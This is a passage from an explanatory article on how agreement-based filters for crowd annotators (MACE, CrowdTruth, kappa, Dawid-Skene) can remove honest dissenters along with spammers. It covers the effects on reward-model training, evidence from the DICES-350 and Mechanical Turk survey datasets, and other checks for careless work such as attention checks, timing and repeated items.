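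The Dawid-Skene model keeps every annotator, but its weights have an effect similar to removing some of them. For the version with one accuracy figure per annotator, *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) gives a vote the weight ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), where *w* is the annotator's accuracy. A vote from group A has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and a vote from group B has a weight of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36, about an eighth as much. Group B makes up 30% of the annotators but has 5% of the total weight.

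This weighting makes sense when questions have correct answers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) shows that in certain settings it comes close to minimizing an upper limit on the average error rate. But when people disagree about a joke, neither answer is an error, and the weights only reflect how often each person sided with group A.

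Both models fail because they allow only one true label per item. If a joke offends one group and amuses another, the models must treat one of those reactions as a mistake or as spam. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, warn that such a model can lead a buyer to mistake good annotators who systematically disagree for poor ones. Their model allows each group a separate true label.

Confusion matrices help only a little. If group B calls more jokes offensive than group A does, the full Dawid-Skene model can correct for this, but it would do so by using B's answers to infer A's labels. The result would still leave out B's own view of the jokes.

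Shared taste also breaks the assumption that annotators err independently. If two members of group B each erred independently on 41% of the jokes, they would both disagree with the majority on about 17%. In the example, they both disagree with it on 36%, nearly always because the joke is contested. That overlap is evidence of a common cause, such as shared taste or a shared misunderstanding.

Something similar can happen on factual tasks. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid-Skene with a plain majority vote. Dawid-Skene does better when spammers greatly outnumber experts, but worse in a case where some annotators are experts on only one type of item, because it gives them most of the weight and then mislabels the other type. A plain vote assumes less about the annotators, so wrong assumptions affect it less.

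### The effect on a reward model

Suppose the contested items are pairs of chatbot responses, one to A's taste and one to B's. Developers often train reward models on such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the responses have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that an annotator prefers response 1 is

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

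Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, and a larger gap moves the higher-scoring response's probability closer to 100%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the annotators' choices. If a share *p* of annotators chose response 1, the gap that fits this pair best is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Treatment of group B | Support for A's option on a contested pair | Best-fitting reward gap |
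|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 68% | 0.75 |
| Down-weight, as in Dawid-Skene | 90% | 2.25 |
| Drop | 95% | 2.94 |

Down-weighting dissenters has most of the effect of dropping them. Either way, a pair that divided the annotators looks much like one on which nearly everyone agreed. Training only on the majority label goes further, because A's option then has 100% support, and no finite gap between the two options' scores is large enough to fit that pair on its own.

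Keeping the dissenters' answers is necessary for an accurate gap, but it may not be enough, because a reward model has to generalize to pairs it hasn't seen. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two public preference datasets, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's choice. Even the models trained on every choice favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Skywork, a large reward model they tested, gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on the better response, and 0.76 when most called the pair a tie. The researchers had more success with models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number.

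### Why higher agreement doesn't validate a filter

In the 70/30 example, average agreement with the majority before filtering is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 59%, or 84%. It rises to 95% after the buyer drops group B, though no annotator has become more careful. Removing the lowest scorers raises the average whoever they are, so the buyer can't tell from the increase whether the filter removed spammers or dissenters.

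*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), for example, collected 1,149,144 ratings of images made by software that shows a person wearing different clothes. The researchers removed annotators who failed any of five dummy tasks with unambiguous answers, gave the same response on more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This left 480,412 ratings. They then discarded whole questionnaires with low agreement, leaving 431,800. Average agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.286 to 0.550, which the researchers took as a sign of substantially improved consistency.

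The dummy tasks are good evidence that the remaining annotators were paying attention. The rise in agreement adds little to that evidence, because the researchers had selected questionnaires by agreement. But their limit for individual annotators was lenient enough that Group B, which disagrees with the majority on 41% of the jokes, would have passed.

High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee correct labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a series of tests for finding annotators who agree closely when they judge summaries. Eight of 200 candidates (4%) passed. Selecting annotators this way produced high agreement at a lower cost than filtering with MACE afterwards, but the researchers cautioned that the correctness of the annotators' answers "was not guaranteed".

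Average agreement can also hide a split in taste, even before any annotators are filtered out. In the 70/30 example, the average kappa across all pairs of annotators is about 0.54. A crowd that shared one taste but made mistakes 13% of the time would have the same average. *VIRATrustData* reports 0.54 on one of its questions and calls it reasonable for a subjective task. That figure could come from two careful groups with different tastes or from one less careful group, and the buyer would have a reason to look for better annotators only in the second case.

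### Filtering more than once

Buyers sometimes repeat a filter, scoring the remaining annotators against a new majority. Annotators who passed the first time can then fail, because those removed may have agreed with them.

Suppose the 70 people in group A split into two subgroups, with 40 in A1 and 30 in A2. On 40% of the jokes, both subgroups disagree with group B, as before. On another 20%, only A1 dissents, and on a further 20%, only A2 does. Everyone agrees about the remaining 20%. The slip rate is still 5% and the pass mark is 70%.

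| Group | Annotators | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 77% | 95% |
| A2 | 30 | 77% | 59% |
| B | 30 | 59% | Removed |

In the first round, each part of group A loses the vote on 20% of the jokes and still passes. Once group B is removed, A1 outvotes A2 wherever they differ, including on the jokes where A2 used to win with B's support. A2 now loses on 40% of the jokes and fails, although its members have not changed any answers. Average agreement rises from 72% to 80% after the first removal and to 95% after the second, when only 40 of the original 100 annotators remain.

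Removing group B also reverses the majority label on the 20% of jokes where A2 and B had outvoted A1. Removing a minority can therefore change the result even for a buyer who keeps only the majority label, because that minority may belong to the winning side on some items.

A rule that always drops the lowest scorers can keep removing people indefinitely, as Hovy and colleagues' warning about raising agreement implies, whereas a fixed pass mark stops removing them once everyone left has passed. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) describes a method that sets a limit in advance. People compared pairs of images to judge software that creates new video frames. The researchers estimated a quality scale from all the comparisons, ranked annotators by how well their answers fitted it, and kept the best-fitting annotators until they had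 a chosen share of the data, 40% in their experiment. They then re-estimated the scale from that data and repeated the ranking until the scale stopped changing. The chosen share keeps the dataset from shrinking indefinitely, but each new scale is based on the answers of the people who best fitted the previous one.

### Could the dissenters be mistaken?

Low scores often come from error on factual tasks and on the factual parts of a preference comparison. But the 59% score alone doesn't distinguish honest dissent from guessing, because a member of group B who reads every joke would get the same score as someone with A's taste who guesses on most of them.

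Zhang and colleagues looked at how often disagreement comes from error. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of the comparisons in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, including samples left out of the published version of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these comparisons and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length or detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

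The researchers assigned these causes using their own judgment, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). But errors would have to be far more common than they estimated to account for most of the disagreement. A buyer who treats every dissenting preference as a mistake will usually be wrong, though checking for factual errors is still worthwhile.

Repeating some items, as in a pilot, gives better evidence. *Consistency is Key* (2023) likewise treats disagreement as a likely sign of valid differences when annotators are consistent with themselves. In the 70/30 example, a member of group B would repeat her answer about 90% of the time, compared with only about 52% for the person who reached 59% by guessing.

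A buyer can also choose not to remove annotators for disagreement alone. *PhyGround* (2026) collected scores for how well AI-generated videos follow physical laws such as gravity. It measured how far each annotator's scores were from other people's, but removed someone only if there was another warning sign, such as identical scores for every quality of a video. The paper explains that honest annotators occasionally disagree, for example because some are stricter than others. The combined checks still removed 107 of the 459 annotators.

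### Lowering the pass mark

The buyer can also set a lower pass mark, which works if few items are contested. When 10% are contested, group B scores 86%, so any pass mark below about 80% leaves a reasonable margin for luck. But as the contested share rises, the gap between group B's scores and the spammers' disappears.

| Pass mark | Group B fails if the contested share exceeds | Jokes an A member can click through at random and still pass | Chance that a random clicker passes after 100 jokes |
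|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 33% | Less than 0.01% |
| 70% | 28% | 56% | Less than 0.01% |
| 60% | 39% | 78% | 3% |
| 55% | 44% | 89% | 18% |

In the original example, the buyer would need a pass mark below 59% to keep group B. At 55%, someone in group A could skip nearly nine jokes in ten and still pass. The buyer also has to choose the pass mark without knowing the share of jokes that are contested, which is often what the project set out to measure.

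Some buyers set the cutoff relative to the other annotators' scores. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of news headlines labelled for emotion, discarded the work of anyone whose agreement with the majority was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the 70/30 example, the average is 84% and the standard deviation is 16.5 points, so the cutoff is about 51% and group B passes. If group B had only ten members, the average would be 91%, the standard deviation 11 points and the cutoff about 70%, and all ten would fail.

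Ignoring chance, a rule of this kind removes a minority group whenever it makes up less than a fifth of the annotators, whether its members disagree about many items or only a few. It keeps larger minorities because their own low scores widen the range that counts as normal.

Fleisig and colleagues found that removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best when the aim is to preserve variation. In the example, if five of the 100 annotators were random clickers, a rule that dropped the lowest five would probably catch most of them. If there were no random clickers, the rule would drop five members of group B.

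### When a product needs one answer

A developer may also reply that it must choose between A and B because its chatbot has to give some response. Group A wins the contested pairs whether its option has 68% support or 95%. If the developer only needs the more popular option on each pair, and the removed annotators never decide the vote, the filter doesn't change the choice.

The filter can change which response wins when the responses differ in more than taste. Suppose one response has the tone that group A likes, while the other has B's tone and is also more accurate. Everyone values the extra accuracy at 2.5 points of reward, and the reward model adds the scores for tone and accuracy together. With all the annotators included, A's tone is worth 0.75 points, and the more accurate response wins. After the filter, A's tone is worth 2.94 points, and the less accurate response wins. Yet if all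 100 original annotators voted on this pair directly, and each weighed tone and accuracy in the same way, about 57 would choose the more accurate response.

Even a single policy for all users can depend on what minorities think. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse a request if any users believe it should, or to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Neither rule automatically favors the majority, and a developer can't apply the first after removing the annotators who would object. A developer might also prefer a response that nearly everyone finds acceptable to one that most people like best. In Chua and colleagues' study of Malaysian prompts, the responses shown in one of the three positions ranked first on only 14 of 107 prompts, but at least two of the three judges accepted them on 73.

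Even when a majority vote is the right way to decide, outvoting people is different from removing them. Coyne notes that majority rule is often thought to give the losers a reason to accept the result, especially when there are many votes on different issues and they have a chance of winning others. Subgroups A1 and A2 are in that position before filtering, since each wins some votes and loses others. Group B loses on every joke where it disagrees with a united group A, and can influence the outcome only where A1 and A2 are divided. A filter that removes group B takes away that influence too.

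## What agreement filters removed in data with known spammers

The 70/30 example contained no spammers, so every annotator the filter removed was a loss. Real crowds do contain spammers, and a buyer may accept losing a few dissenters to get rid of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many spammers and how many dissenters a filter removes. To count them, researchers need data in which evidence other than agreement has identified the spammers, and few projects keep spammers' answers. Fleisig and colleagues obtained two datasets that included these answers and ran three common filters on both.

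### Two datasets that kept the spammers

The first dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 annotators in the United States judge every conversation, using 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and similar matters. A "yes" to any question made an annotator's overall rating "unsafe". They recruited annotators of different ages and racial groups to record how views of safety vary. Afterwards they marked 19 annotators (15%) as unreliable, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

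The second dataset is a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their pay, privacy and the checks that buyers impose on them, described in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of its opinion questions, which 207 people answered on a seven-point scale, and counted 40 of them (19%) as spammers. Huang and colleagues had looked for spam in the survey's required written answers. Two of the team searched for text copied from the question, identical answers in several responses, numbers where the question didn't ask for one, and incoherent replies. This evidence was separate from the workers' ratings, whereas the evidence in DICES-350 came partly from ratings.

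On each dataset, Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE competence score, by CrowdTruth worker quality score and by average Cohen's kappa. They removed a few of the lowest-scoring annotators, then gradually more. For comparison, they removed annotators at random.

### Accuracy and lost variation

The accuracy of a spam filter is the share of annotators it classifies correctly, counting both the spammers it removes and the genuine annotators it keeps. A filter that removes nobody from DICES-350 keeps all 104 genuine annotators but misses all 19 spammers, so its accuracy is 104/123, or 85%. On the survey, a filter that removes nobody classifies 167 of 207 people correctly, or 81%.

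Each spammer removed adds one correct classification, and each genuine annotator removed takes one away. If a filter removes *k* people from DICES-350 and *s* of them are spammers, then

accuracy = (104 − *k* + 2*s*) / 123

The filter's accuracy exceeds 85%, the accuracy of removing nobody, only if more than half of the people removed are spammers. If 40% of them were spammers, the filter would do far better than chance but would still be less accurate than removing nobody. A buyer who thinks keeping a spammer is worse than losing an honest annotator might still want such a filter, so its effect on the labels matters too.

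Fleisig and colleagues tracked that effect with four measures. To see how they work, suppose ten genuine annotators judge one conversation. Six say "safe" (counted as 0) and four say "unsafe" (counted as 1), and a filter then removes two of the four who said "unsafe".

| Measure | What it records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the answers are spread over the options | 0.97 bits | 0.81 bits |
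| Standard deviation | How far answers typically lie from the average | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Mean absolute error | Gap between the remaining annotators' average and the genuine annotators' average | 0 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence | How far the shares of each answer have moved from the genuine annotators' shares | 0 | 0.07 bits |

Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of annotators who gave each answer. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when two answers get half the votes each. KL divergence is Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), where *p* is an answer's share after filtering and *q* is its share among genuine annotators. In the study, the standard deviation is calculated over all the labels in a dataset, and the other three measures are averages over its items.

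A fall in entropy can be good or bad. Removing people who click at random should lower entropy, while removing people who always give the same answer should raise it. The error and the KL divergence are easier to interpret because they compare the filtered data with the answers of everyone the researchers had not marked as a spammer.

### Results with the real spammers

On DICES-350, MACE and kappa were more accurate than keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10% of the annotators. They were most accurate when they removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 4%, which is at most five people. Even if all five were spammers, accuracy would rise only from 85% to 89%, and 14 spammers would remain. The accuracy of CrowdTruth and random removal quickly fell below 85%. On the survey, no filter exceeded 81% accuracy at any cut-off.

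Knowing the number of spammers would not help a buyer much. If a buyer knew that the survey had 40 spammers and removed the 40 lowest scorers, at least 20 of the people removed would be genuine and at least 20 spammers would remain, because accuracy never rose above 81%.

| Measure | DICES-350 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Generally fell under all three filters, most under CrowdTruth | Same |
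| Standard deviation | Fell under CrowdTruth but not under MACE or kappa | Fell under all three, most under CrowdTruth |
| Mean absolute error | Eventually rose, fastest under CrowdTruth | Changed little below 5% removed, then rose |
| KL divergence | Fluctuated widely | Fairly steady, then rose |

The rising error means the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine annotators. Some drift is normal when a sample shrinks, no matter who is removed, and the KL results on DICES-350 are too erratic to add much evidence. The fall in entropy is harder to explain by chance, because random removal didn't produce it. CrowdTruth cut variation the most, although its designers meant it to allow for ambiguity. This may be partly because it repeatedly lowers the weight of small groups.

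Leaving spammers in the data also distorts the labels. If 42 of the 104 genuine DICES-350 annotators call a conversation unsafe and all 19 spammers call it safe, including the spammers lowers the share of "unsafe" ratings from 40% to 34%.

| Treatment | Share who say "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Remove exactly the 19 spammers | 42/104 = 40% |
| Remove nobody | 42/123 = 34% |
| Remove the 19 spammers and ten dissenters who said "unsafe" | 32/94 = 34% |
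| Remove nine spammers and ten dissenters who said "unsafe" | 32/104 = 31% |

For this conversation, losing ten dissenters reduces accuracy as much as keeping 19 spammers. The last row is a bad case, because it assumes that everyone removed by mistake had said "unsafe". But it shows how a filter that finds almost half the spammers can leave the data less accurate than no filter.

### How the spammers behaved

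To see why the filters missed so many spammers, Fleisig and colleagues calculated the entropy of each annotator's answers across all items. Most spammers fell within the normal range for genuine annotators in entropy, MACE score and CrowdTruth score. The exceptions, mainly on DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they repeated one answer. MACE gave many of these spammers low scores, but CrowdTruth caught only some.

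Fleisig and colleagues conclude that spammers are often less random than honest annotators, the reverse of what many filters assume. On DICES-350 this conclusion is partly circular, because giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for marking someone as a spammer. Anyone who clicked at random but took a normal amount of time might have been missed and counted as genuine.

The finding that most spammers rate like everyone else has better support. In the survey, the evidence of spam came from written answers, and the people who wrote nonsense still gave mostly unremarkable ratings. But each person gave only 16 ratings, so even quite odd behaviour would be hard to detect.

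### Tests with invented spammers

Fleisig and colleagues then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones, whose behaviour they could control. Some answered at random, and others always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

All three filters were good at finding random spammers, the kind they assume, on both datasets. Accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers, as expected if spammers rank lowest. Entropy fell, which here was a sign of success.

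Spammers who always gave the most common answer were much harder to find. On DICES-350, MACE identified them perfectly, but CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, all three methods did worse than removing nobody. Such a spammer agrees with many people, especially when the genuine annotators are divided among several other answers. This explains CrowdTruth's failure better than kappa's, because the spammer should have a kappa of about 0 with any annotator whose answers vary. But if the calculation counts two of these spammers as agreeing perfectly, they raise each other's average kappa, which may partly explain why kappa failed too.

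MACE's opposite results come from the labels it inferred. On DICES-350, some conversations appeared to be safe and others unsafe, so a person who said "safe" every time stood out as a spammer. On the survey, the answers to most questions clustered around the same point on the scale. If that point was 4, MACE would infer that the true answer to nearly every question was 4, and a spammer who always clicked 4 would appear to be right nearly every time.

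The model's formula shows the problem. If the inferred answer is 4 on every question, and the spammer's habit is to click 4 every time, the probability of each answer is

θ × 1 + (1 − θ) × 1 = 1

This is true for any competence θ, so the answers can't show whether the person is perfectly competent or never reads the questions. A prior that favours spammers using all the options equally, like the one in the original MACE paper, makes perfect competence the more likely explanation. Genuine respondents with strong opinions were further from the inferred answers, so they looked less competent than the spammers. A buyer can check for this before using MACE by seeing whether the inferred labels are nearly all the same.

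The simulations don't fully explain the real results. On DICES-350, kappa failed on the simulated spammers who repeated one answer, but it did about as well as MACE on the real spammers. The real spammers probably mixed several kinds of behaviour.

### What the study leaves open

Two datasets are weak evidence for a rule such as "remove fewer than 5%". Both contain opinions or sensitive judgments, in English, with an unusually high number of answers per item. Most projects collect three to five, which leaves filters less data for measuring agreement. The spammer labels also depend on judgment. If Aroyo and colleagues marked a fast but honest annotator as unreliable, a filter that correctly kept that person would be scored as making an error.

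Fleisig and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered labels, so their results don't show how much of the distortion would reach a finished system. Other work suggests that models may serve dissenters poorly even when nobody removes them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict how each annotator will rate a text. Across 46 English datasets, the algorithms made larger errors on annotators who disagreed with others more often. Giving fewer ratings was not significantly associated with larger errors, so a shortage of data from each dissenter is probably not the main reason. Careless annotators may account for some of the link between disagreement and error, though, since random ratings can't be predicted.

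### Which views the majority outvotes

On DICES-350, dissenters often agreed with experts. Aroyo and colleagues report that labels from trust and safety experts differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these (30% of all conversations), the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe", so annotators who dissented by saying "unsafe" agreed with the expert. A developer would be wrong to treat their dissent as carelessness, whether it wanted annotators to apply its safety policy or wanted to know how opinions vary.

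In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) made an early attempt to find out whether majority labels favour some social groups. They calculated each annotator's kappa with the majority label on eight tasks, including hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. On some tasks, many annotators agreed with the majority only slightly more than expected by chance. For disgust, for example, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, where annotators judged whether a text was positive or negative, about a third of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been careless or misunderstood the task.

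The sentiment data also included annotators' race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, while Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The published test appears to use about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators in the dataset, so the evidence for the racial difference may be weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

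The gap is also small compared with the variation within each group (the standard deviation was 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators). But a filter removes the lowest scorers, and a small difference in averages can have a larger effect among them. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.1 would remove about 11% of White annotators and 16% of Black annotators. Most of the people removed could still be White, depending on the make-up of the crowd. Prabhakaran and colleagues didn't filter anyone, so these percentages are only illustrations based on their averages.

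*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled annotators' safety judgments as rules. For most demographic groups, the researchers found rules that picked out items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. They found fewer such disagreements for women, White people, Generation Z and people with college degrees, each the largest group in its category. This fits the explanation that larger groups have more influence on the majority label. Because the rules could only make an item look more unsafe, the method was not suited to finding groups that are more lenient than the majority.

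### Who loses their place

Evidence that a group is often outvoted is only indirect evidence about filters. Few studies report how many people from each social group an agreement filter removed. DICES-350 provides these counts for a manual filter, because Aroyo and colleagues list their annotators by group with and without the 19 they removed.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
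| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

The filter removed men at almost three times the rate of women, and it removed no Latine annotators. The other racial groups had similar removal rates. The numbers are small, and with ten groups to compare, one or two large gaps could arise by chance. This filter relied on signs such as speed and repetition, so the table can't show whom MACE or CrowdTruth would remove. The dataset has everything needed to find out, including each annotator's ratings and demographic details.

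Removing annotators also affects later research. *GRASP* (2023), which presents a method for studying disagreement between social groups, analysed DICES-350 with only the 104 remaining annotators. Its analysis therefore excluded any honest annotators among the 19 removed, although the dataset was meant to record disagreement.

Surveys and psychology experiments offer some evidence on attention checks, which don't depend on agreement. In a study of 203 students, *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts*, the researchers excluded 65 people, mostly for failing at least one of five checks. Those excluded were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern, but didn't differ significantly in age or gender. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* tested a different kind of check in several survey experiments and found that performance was consistently linked only to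 age and race, not to political views. The links were modest. If that holds for annotation, such checks should do less harm to political dissenters than an agreement filter does.

Counts by group are accurate only if people describe themselves truthfully, and spammers have a reason not to. Pew Research Center reports that bogus respondents in online surveys disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want to recruit these groups. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality Between Amazon's Mechanical Turk* reports that 14.4% of Mechanical Turk respondents said they had a health condition that doesn't exist, compared with 0.5% of respondents from a conventional survey panel. Removing the respondents who claimed a fake condition also reduced the number who identified as Hispanic. A buyer who saw only that reduction might think the filter was biased against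 Hispanic people, but some of those removed may not have been Hispanic.

Honest annotators sometimes give false demographic details too. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52.0% of respondents said questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Many worried about their privacy. A buyer who wants to know which groups a filter removes will get better data if it explains why it is asking, keeps the answers confidential and lets people decline.

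## Finding careless annotators without using agreement

The agreement filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested missed most of the real spammers, so a buyer needs other evidence of careless work. The best evidence doesn't depend on an annotator's opinions. If someone answers a question about a 300-word text after two seconds, she hasn't read it, whichever answer she chose. A buyer can judge any sign of carelessness by asking whether careful people with opposite opinions would show it equally often. Some of these checks cost almost nothing, while others need extra labels or written answers.

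### Attention checks and undisputed questions

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as "Choose the third option". It takes a few seconds and finds people who click without reading, but careful people sometimes fail it too. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, gave a 34-question survey to 1,000 people on the marketplace CrowdFlower. They deliberately left out some of the platform's usual quality controls, and 432 people, some of them honest, failed at least one of two simple checks. Gadiraju and colleagues call all 432 "untrustworthy", but point out that they aren't necessarily malicious.

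Adding more checks makes this problem worse if one mistake is enough to remove an annotator. Suppose a careful annotator gets 5% of checks wrong. Over five checks, she has a 23% chance of getting at least one wrong, but only a 2% chance of getting two or more wrong. Someone who clicks at random on checks with four options will get at least two of the five wrong 98% of the time. The buyer should therefore allow one mistake.

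Another weakness of attention checks is that software can answer them automatically, as Pei, Mayer and colleagues showed in *Attention Please*. They warned that irresponsible respondents could use such software to pass the checks. A spammer can also learn to recognize the checks, because an instruction to choose the third option looks nothing like the rest of the job.

Checks that ask about the item itself are harder for annotators to spot. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) describe a proposal by Kittur, Chi and Suh to add verifiable questions to subjective tasks, chosen so that answering them correctly takes as much effort as doing the whole task. If the task is to say whether a joke is offensive, the buyer could first ask who the joke is about. This question can serve as a gold item because it has a factual answer, even though the task is about taste. But an honest annotator who reads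 the language poorly can still fail it, and a spammer can pass it by giving the joke to a chatbot.

Sometimes the buyer needs inattentive people. In *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021) examine how screening affects phishing research, where attention is part of what researchers want to measure. A developer who wants to know whether hurried users will notice a chatbot's warning has the same problem, since screening would remove the people most likely to miss it.

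### Time and other records of the work

Marketplaces usually record how long each answer took, so the time is easy to check. At 250 words a minute, reading 300 words takes 72 seconds. An answer after five seconds is good evidence that the annotator didn't read the text, but an answer after 50 seconds may come from a fast reader. The buyer should set the minimum time from the length of the item rather than flag a fixed share of the fastest annotators.

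*Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) uses completion time only as supporting evidence, because people can do good work quickly. In its experiments, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and some pairs were easy. A practised annotator may also answer quickly after recognizing a text that appears several times. Spammers can avoid the time check by leaving the page open before they click.

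Other records can suggest that one person controls several accounts, as when ten accounts use the same network address and give identical answers within minutes of one another. But a shared address alone is weak evidence, since it may belong to a household, an office or a service that hides its users' locations. Spammers can also use such a service to make their accounts look unrelated.

### Runs and patterns of answers

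To find spammers who follow a pattern, Ba and colleagues use a Markov chain, here a table of how often one answer follows another. If someone alternates between "yes" and "no", the totals are an unremarkable 50% each, but the table shows that each answer always follows the other.

An honest annotator can also give the same answer many times in a row. Suppose she finds 5% of comments harmful and the comments appear in random order. She will call 20 comments in a row harmless 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If she finds half of them harmful, the chance is about one in a million. Someone who is never offended by jokes may answer "not offensive" to all of them. The buyer would need to know an annotator's opinions to decide whether a run was suspicious.

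Preference comparisons allow a better test if the buyer randomly decides which response appears on the left. An annotator who reads both should choose the left one about half the time, whatever her tastes. Over 100 comparisons, she has a 96% chance of choosing it between 40 and 60 times, and about a 1 in 25,000 chance of choosing it 70 times or more. An honest annotator may still slightly favour one side, so the limit should allow for that. Someone who clicks at random will pass this test, which is one reason to repeat some items.

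### Repeated and reworded items

A repeated item compares an annotator with herself. In the 70/30 example, an annotator who reports her own view with probability *a* gives the same answer twice with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

With *a* at 95%, this gives the repeat rate of about 90% mentioned earlier, and the rate is the same for both groups. Suppose the buyer repeats 20 jokes and requires at least 15 matching answers. A careful annotator would fail about 1% of the time, and a random clicker would pass about 2% of the time. But someone who answers "no" to everything is perfectly consistent, so the buyer also needs to check for people who give the same answer every time.

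*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At least 20 other items should come between an item and its repeat, so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. At those rates, an annotator must label roughly 190 to 400 items before the buyer can estimate that annotator's consistency well, and many people leave a job sooner. In the paper's cost example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

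Careful annotators can also give inconsistent answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an annotator's lasting tendencies from the effects of her circumstances. Fatigue, hunger or a noisy room can make even a knowledgeable and conscientious person answer the same question differently. An annotator may also have changed her mind, or never had a settled view.

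Reworded items test whether an annotator responds to a question's meaning or to its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues would treat a request for steps to hack a computer as equivalent to a request for steps to gain unauthorized access to a computer system. They would not pair "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the second question adds a requirement. Writing good pairs takes skill, and an annotator who notices a real difference between two supposedly equivalent questions may look inconsistent.

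### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same annotator and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

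Both percentages include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and scoring two different responses differently isn't necessarily a contradiction. Only 44 pairs were exact repeats, with the same prompt, response and chatbot. The researchers classified only repeats with inconsistent scores, so these 44 don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items. When the researchers used a wider pool of PRISM pairs, the inconsistent share rose to about 55%, so the 20% figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

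In PluriHarms, no annotator rated the same prompt twice. The 673 comparisons are between one annotator's ratings of two similar prompts. They came from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the researchers judged to be equivalent. One of the other pairs matched a question about how a school records grades with a more general question about pupils' personal details. For the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Annotators as a group rated the first wording about 15 points higher, so the wording seems to have influenced many of them.

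Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, which they apply to the 44 exact repeats in PRISM.

| Type of response | Example of one annotator's scores | Cases | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real preference but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" | 25 | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
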